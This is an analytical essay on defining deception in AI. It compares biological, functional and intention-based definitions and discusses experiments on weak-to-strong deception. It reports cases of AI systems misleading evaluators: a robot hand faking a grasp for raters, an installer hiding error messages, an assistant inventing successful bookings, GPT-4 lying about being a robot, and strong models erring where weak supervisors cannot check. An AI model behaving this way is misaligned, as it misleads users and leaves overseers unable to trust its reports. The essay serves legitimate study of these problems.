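Biologists need a definition of deception that works for animals without intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe the standard biological view, on which a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation, benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures the information that a signal $m$ carries about a state of the world $q$ as

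$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

A signal carries misinformation if this number is positive for a state that is not the case. Suppose a rater puts the chance of a grasp at 25 percent before watching a clip and at 90 percent after seeing the hand hover. The clip then carries $\log_2(0.90/0.25) = \log_2 3.6$, or about 1.85 bits, in favour of a grasp that never happened. A smudge on the lens could have the same effect, and the conditions about benefit and harm are meant to exclude such accidents.

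Artiga and Paternotte reject those conditions, because a white lie still deceives when it benefits the person who hears it and leaves the person who tells it worse off. They instead call something deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation (or to keep information from someone) and it does so. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misleads the others without deceiving them, since alarm calls exist because they are usually informative.

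Training by reward gives behaviours functions in the same way that natural selection does. If raters preferred the clips of the hand hovering because they thought they saw a grasp, then the hand hovers because hovering misled them, and the hovering is deceptive. If they only thought that the hand had come closer, misleading them explains much less of the behaviour. Nobody knows which of these the raters thought.

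Asking the same question distinguishes other cases that look alike. Training preserved the installer's suppression of error messages because the resulting log hid failures. CycleGAN's hidden pattern persisted because it gave the second network accurate information about the original photograph. The discriminator's failure to detect the pattern allowed it to persist but did not cause training to favour it, so misleading the discriminator is not the pattern's function.

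*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends the approach to people, arguing that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends it. *Deception as mimicry* refines the theory in reply to critics by treating deception as a kind of mimicry. This account fits both the hand, which looked like a grasping hand, and the installer, whose log after a hidden failure is identical to that of an agent that never tried.

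Here, functional deception means behaviour that regularly causes false beliefs and persists because it does so. Artiga and Paternotte's definition is slightly wider because it requires only misinformation, which a test program can arguably receive without having beliefs. Intentional deception means causing a false belief on purpose, which requires modelled intent.

### A definition that brings belief back in

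Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, adapt the biologists' idea of signalling to AI. A system's signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action benefits the system, or could benefit it.
2. The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief differs from the system's own belief.

They present this definition as not presupposing intent, but its condition about the system's own belief still requires a mental state, and the robot hand may have had no belief about whether it was holding the ball. The definition is even harder to apply to the NetHack agents, because if they believed anything, it was presumably that the Oracle stood next to them, which is also what the success check registered.

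The same condition includes cases that most people would exclude. Suppose a salesman wrongly thinks a car is faulty and assures the buyer that it is sound. By this definition he has deceived the buyer, but because he has given the buyer a true belief, it is more natural to say that he lied and failed to deceive. In their summary, Chen and colleagues refer to false beliefs instead, which would include the hand and exclude the salesman.

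They also cite the boat in CoastRunners as an example of an agent signalling to its reward function, although that function made no error.

Chen and colleagues list signs that a false statement is strategic rather than accidental. The system makes the statement more often when it benefits from doing so, keeps making it in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver does. They use these signs to separate deception from "bullshit", in which any gain is incidental. By that standard, the shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on customer satisfaction was probably deceiving its customers, because training for approval had made its false claims far more common, even though their paper is titled *Machine Bullshit*.

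### Intention in a causal game

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have given a formal definition of deception that does require intention. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain it with a small war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat. An enemy sees this choice and then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the army is weak. The army gains 2 if it avoids an attack, and 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

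The army's best policy is to defend whether it is strong or weak. The enemy then learns nothing from seeing it defend, still thinks it is probably strong, and leaves it alone. A weak army gets a payoff of 2 this way. If it retreated, the enemy would attack and the army would get only 1.

The definition describes belief and intention by what an agent would do if things were different:

- An agent **believes** a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.
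- An agent **intends** an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch.
- An agent **deceives** another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the agent does not believe it.

The weak army meets all the conditions for deception. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the army would prefer retreating, with a total payoff of 3, to defending, with a payoff of 2. It therefore defends in order to avoid an attack. The enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, and the army does not believe this itself.

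A program can apply the definition because it refers only to behaviour. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that checks every possible situation in a game, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. In two small games, the learner found the best honest policy. Sahbane and colleagues also tried removing the learner's influence over the other player during training. This worked in the war game but failed in a game where influencing the other player was the only way to earn any reward, because the learner had nothing to learn from.

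The definition requires less than modelled intent in two ways. The agent must intend the other's decision, but need not intend the false belief behind it. The agent also only has to lack that belief itself, a condition that something with no beliefs meets. Whether the robot hand deceived the raters therefore depends almost entirely on whether it intended their choice. After training, the policy follows the same rule whether or not approval is guaranteed, which suggests that the hand did not intend their choice.

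The table applies the definitions to the main cases. The last column treats the trained policy alone as the agent.

| Case | Pattern of false beliefs | Signalling, as worded | Function | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Yes | Only if the hand has beliefs | Yes, if raters thought they saw a grasp | No evidence |
| Installer that discards errors | Yes | Only if the policy has beliefs | Yes | No |
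| Organisms that halted in the test | Only if a test has beliefs | No | Yes, if a test can be misinformed | No |
| CycleGAN's hidden pattern | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| NetHack agents and the false Oracle | Only if the success check has beliefs | No | Yes, if the check can be misinformed | No evidence |
| Quotations invented after RLHF | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Untested |
| GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker | One conversation shows no pattern | Yes | Only if GPT-4 intended it | Probably |

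GPT-4's lie shows the clearest sign of a plan, but it fits poorly with definitions of deception that don't require one, because nobody had rewarded GPT-4 for that lie in the test and a single conversation cannot show that a behaviour is systematic. Park and colleagues do count it as deception, as part of a wider tendency among language models. Under Artiga and Paternotte's account, the lie would qualify if GPT-4 meant to mislead, because an intention can give something its function, as a designer's intention does for a screwdriver.

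### Why intent might matter

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* collected comments from other academics when a journal published Park and colleagues' survey in May 2024. Harin Sellahewa, a dean at the University of Buckingham, questioned whether the systems had acted intentionally, with conscious awareness. He wrote that in most of the examples, a system learns to maximise a reward, and a human programmer sets the criteria for success. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh went further, writing that AI systems "have no concept of deceiving or any intention to do so".

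Many philosophers would agree that deception requires intent. On the traditional account, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. This account excludes honest mistakes and fits how we blame people. In medical ethics, one critic called Hardman's definition of deception implausible because it did not involve intention. *Unintentional deception still deceives* (Hardman, 2023) concedes that the definition needs changing, but not by adding intention.

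Sellahewa's standard is higher than the intentional account requires, because an agent could represent what its judge believes, and act to make that belief false, without being conscious. Rovatsos's claim is plausible for the robot hand but too sweeping for language models, given that GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal what it was.

Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds defended the survey in the same collection, noting that its definition concerns only the effect on people. Park and colleagues reply similarly. A customer who believes a false restaurant booking confirmation goes without dinner, whatever produced it. Philosophers who regard language models as playing roles can say that the model has adopted a deceptive role, but the harm is the same. The incentive is also the same, because an evaluator's mistake rewards an unplanned habit as much as a deliberate plan.

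This is right about harm and incentive, but remedies can depend on how the system works internally. Park and colleagues recommend research on "AI lie detectors", which would compare a model's statements with its internal representation of the truth. Such a detector could not catch a system that does not represent the truth. Intent also affects what happens when the evaluator gets a better view. A fixed habit stops working until further training changes it, whereas a system that models the evaluator may adapt at once.

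### Moving the camera

To test for that difference, researchers can freeze the trained policy so that it can't learn any more, change what the evaluator can see, tell the policy about the change, and record whether its behaviour changes in response.

Suppose the robot hand hovers between the camera and the ball, 5 centimetres from the ball, and the researchers move the camera a quarter of the way round the ball. If the hand stays where it was, the new picture shows it 5 centimetres to one side of the ball, and it no longer appears to be grasping it. To keep looking like it has grasped the ball, the hand has to move about 7 centimetres, to a point between the ball and the camera's new position.

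The researchers should also vary the camera's position independently of what they tell the policy about it. A policy that uses this information would move the hand to the side whenever it was told the camera was there, even if the message was false and moving the hand exposed the gap. If the researchers moved the camera without telling the policy, the hand would stay in front. A policy with a fixed habit would keep the hand in front every time. This design works only if the policy does not receive the raters' pictures, because those would reveal where the camera really is.

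Freezing the policy matters because retraining would produce the same final behaviour without any understanding. Raters would reject the old hover when they saw it from the new angle, and training would reinforce any movement that happened to end on the new line of sight. A few hours later the hand would be hovering there, and a video of the two stages would look as if the robot had worked out where the raters were now watching from. Only the robot's first attempts after the move, with learning switched off, can separate the two explanations.

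How the policy was trained also matters. If the camera never moved during training, the policy could not have learned what a message about the camera's position meant, and would probably ignore it or respond arbitrarily. If the camera moved often and the policy received its coordinates, training could select for a simple rule, such as stopping 5 centimetres from the ball in the direction of the camera. The hand would then pass the test, although the rule does not involve raters.

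A harder version changes something that never varied in training. The researchers could add a second camera at right angles to the first, so that no position hides the gap from both, or give the raters a reading from a touch sensor on the fingers. A rule about directions would not help, but a learner that represented what the raters could find out would have a reason to stop hovering. Giving a simulated hand information about a touch sensor is difficult, because it takes in only the kinds of numbers or images it was trained on.

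It is easier to tell a language model what its evaluator can see. For example, researchers could tell the booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues that the user can now see the tool's error messages, and then check whether it stops inventing successful bookings.

### What a positive result would leave open

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, give reasons for caution about such results. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, was responding to his trainer's breathing. A model could respond to changes in what its evaluator can see in a similarly shallow way.

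Suppose the booking assistant admits failures when told that the user can see errors, and hides them otherwise. The message may have worked as an instruction, since telling a model that the user cannot see something could suggest that the user is not supposed to know. Summerfield and colleagues raise this problem about a study in which researchers instructed models to underperform on tests. The models did, but this may show only that they follow instructions. As a control, researchers could send the booking assistant equally long messages about changes that do not affect what the user can find out.

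The assistant might also distinguish the two situations without representing anyone's beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues criticise the claim that language models "know" when someone is evaluating them. That claim rests on models' ability to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. They point out that a network can tell indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

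To separate what the user believes from what the user can see, researchers could tell the assistant that the user cannot see the errors in the log but has already heard from the hotel that the booking failed. If the assistant then stopped claiming success, it would be responding to something closer to the user's belief.

Even that would not show why it had lied. Sahbane and colleagues' account of intention suggests also telling the assistant that its rating is already fixed. If it went on inventing bookings, the rating was not its reason. If it stopped, it had probably been aiming for approval, though this would not prove that it meant to get that approval by creating the false belief.

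None of these results would show how often a model behaves this way in ordinary use. A negative result would be inconclusive too, because a model might not believe what the researchers told it.

### The information in the training process

Someone might object that the test is wrong to examine the policy by itself. The hand may have had no information about the camera, but its training depended on the camera's position throughout. If the camera had been at the side, training would have put the hand at the side too.

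The raters' choices could easily carry enough information to identify the camera direction. Each choice between two clips provides at most one bit, and picking one direction from 36 takes $\log_2 36$, or about 5.2 bits. A few hundred choices would therefore be plenty, even if many were careless.

However, the update rule receives only the rater's approval, as a score, and not the reason for it, so training never represents a rater's belief as false. The *Photuris* flash was shaped in the same way by the mistakes of many male fireflies, and biologists call it deceptive without supposing that natural selection meant to fool anyone. The objection therefore supports calling the hand's behaviour functional deception, but it does not show an intent to deceive.

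The formal definition from causal games further supports the objection. In that framework, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The frozen hand would not adapt, but the hand together with its training process would. If raters had approved every clip, training would not have favored hovering, so the combined system arguably intended the raters' choice. This follows from defining intention by adaptation alone, which does not distinguish a learner that foresees what its judge will think from one that tries things until something works.

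Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London, another academic who commented on the survey, thinks that whoever gives a system its goals is part of the system and shares responsibility for what it does. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible, but it does not make the robot hand's deception intentional, because OpenAI's researchers wanted the hand to grasp the object and improved the raters' view once they saw what had happened.

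The objection still matters in practice, because a developer who closes one blind spot and resumes training may face a new exploit, even if every policy along the way is mere habit. This happened when Lyu and colleagues banned one empty response and another replaced it.

### Errors where the supervisor is unsure

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "weak-to-strong deception" in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They worried that people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and that such a system could behave well where its supervisors can check its behavior and badly elsewhere. They studied this by having small language models supervise larger ones.

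Yang and colleagues first trained a weak model on 4,000 examples in which people had marked the more harmless of two answers. The weak model then labelled 4,000 new examples, and a stronger model learned from those labels. In some runs, the strong model also had a conflicting objective, either an extra reward for harmful choices or training on examples of helpfulness. They looked for examples that the strong model got right without the conflict and wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new errors on examples where the strong model knows the right answer and the weak model does not. A model counts as knowing an answer if a version of it trained on the human labels gives that answer at least 75 percent confidence.

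When the models had to score answers, nearly all the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. The scores rose with the gap in ability between the two models. Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception. But if 30 percent of the answers that the strong model could lose were in that region, errors scattered at random would produce a score of 0.3. In an analysis with one weak model, Yang and colleagues found that the score rose faster than the region grew, and concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

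The training objective offers a simpler explanation. Let $w$ be the weak model's confidence in the harmless answer, and $M$ the strong model's. Ordinary training pulls $M$ towards $w$. The added reward for harmful choices pulls $M$ towards zero whenever it is below one half, with a strength $\alpha$ that Yang and colleagues set to 0.5. For a single example, the two pulls balance when

$$(M - w) + \alpha M = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M = \frac{w}{1+\alpha} = \frac{w}{1.5}$$

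The strong model can settle on the harmful answer only if this value is below one half, which requires $w < 0.75$. The weak model counts as not knowing when its confidence is below that same threshold. The added reward can therefore keep the strong model on a wrong answer only where the weak model is unsure or mistaken, regardless of what the strong model represents about its supervisor.

This calculation treats each training example separately, while the study counted errors on new examples and found similar patterns with other thresholds. The calculation also leaves out the conflict with helpfulness, although an uncertain label should counteract any competing objective less than a confident one. It may help explain why training only on correct, confident labels did not reduce the deception score. This result puzzled Yang and colleagues, who suspected that strong models have some deeper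 way of perceiving what their supervisors know. But leaving out the uncertain examples also removes the weak model's influence over similar cases, so nothing there counteracts the conflicting objective.

It is also unclear who was deceived. The weak model labelled its examples before the strong model trained on them, and never judged the strong model's answers. It therefore formed no false belief about those answers, and misleading it is not why the errors persisted. The errors meet neither Park and colleagues' definition nor the functional one. Yang and colleagues ask whether strong models "deliberately make mistakes", and their ethics statement describes the misbehaviour as intentional, but their experiments measure only where the errors fall. They acknowledge a similar ambiguity in the runs without a conflict, where they could not separate active deception from the effect of wrong labels.

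*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) uses an even less demanding measure, "blind-spot deception", which is the share of a strong model's errors in which it is confidently wrong while the weak model is close to undecided. The measure doesn't include Yang and colleagues' check that a version of the strong model could get the answer right. A confidently wrong model may therefore be mistaken rather than deceptive, just as a person who sincerely asserts a falsehood is not lying.

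Osooli and colleagues examined statistics across four training methods and found that blind-spot deception was most closely associated with the variance of the strong model's scores. Part of that association may be automatic, since more widely spread scores will more often land far on the wrong side. Using variance as an early warning, as they suggest, could help find unreliable models whether or not the models deceive anyone.

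Yang and colleagues found that the errors shifted when they changed the weak model, but each change involved new training. To test for intent, researchers would have to freeze one strong model, tell it in some prompts that a knowledgeable supervisor would check its answers and in others that a less knowledgeable one would, and see whether its errors changed.
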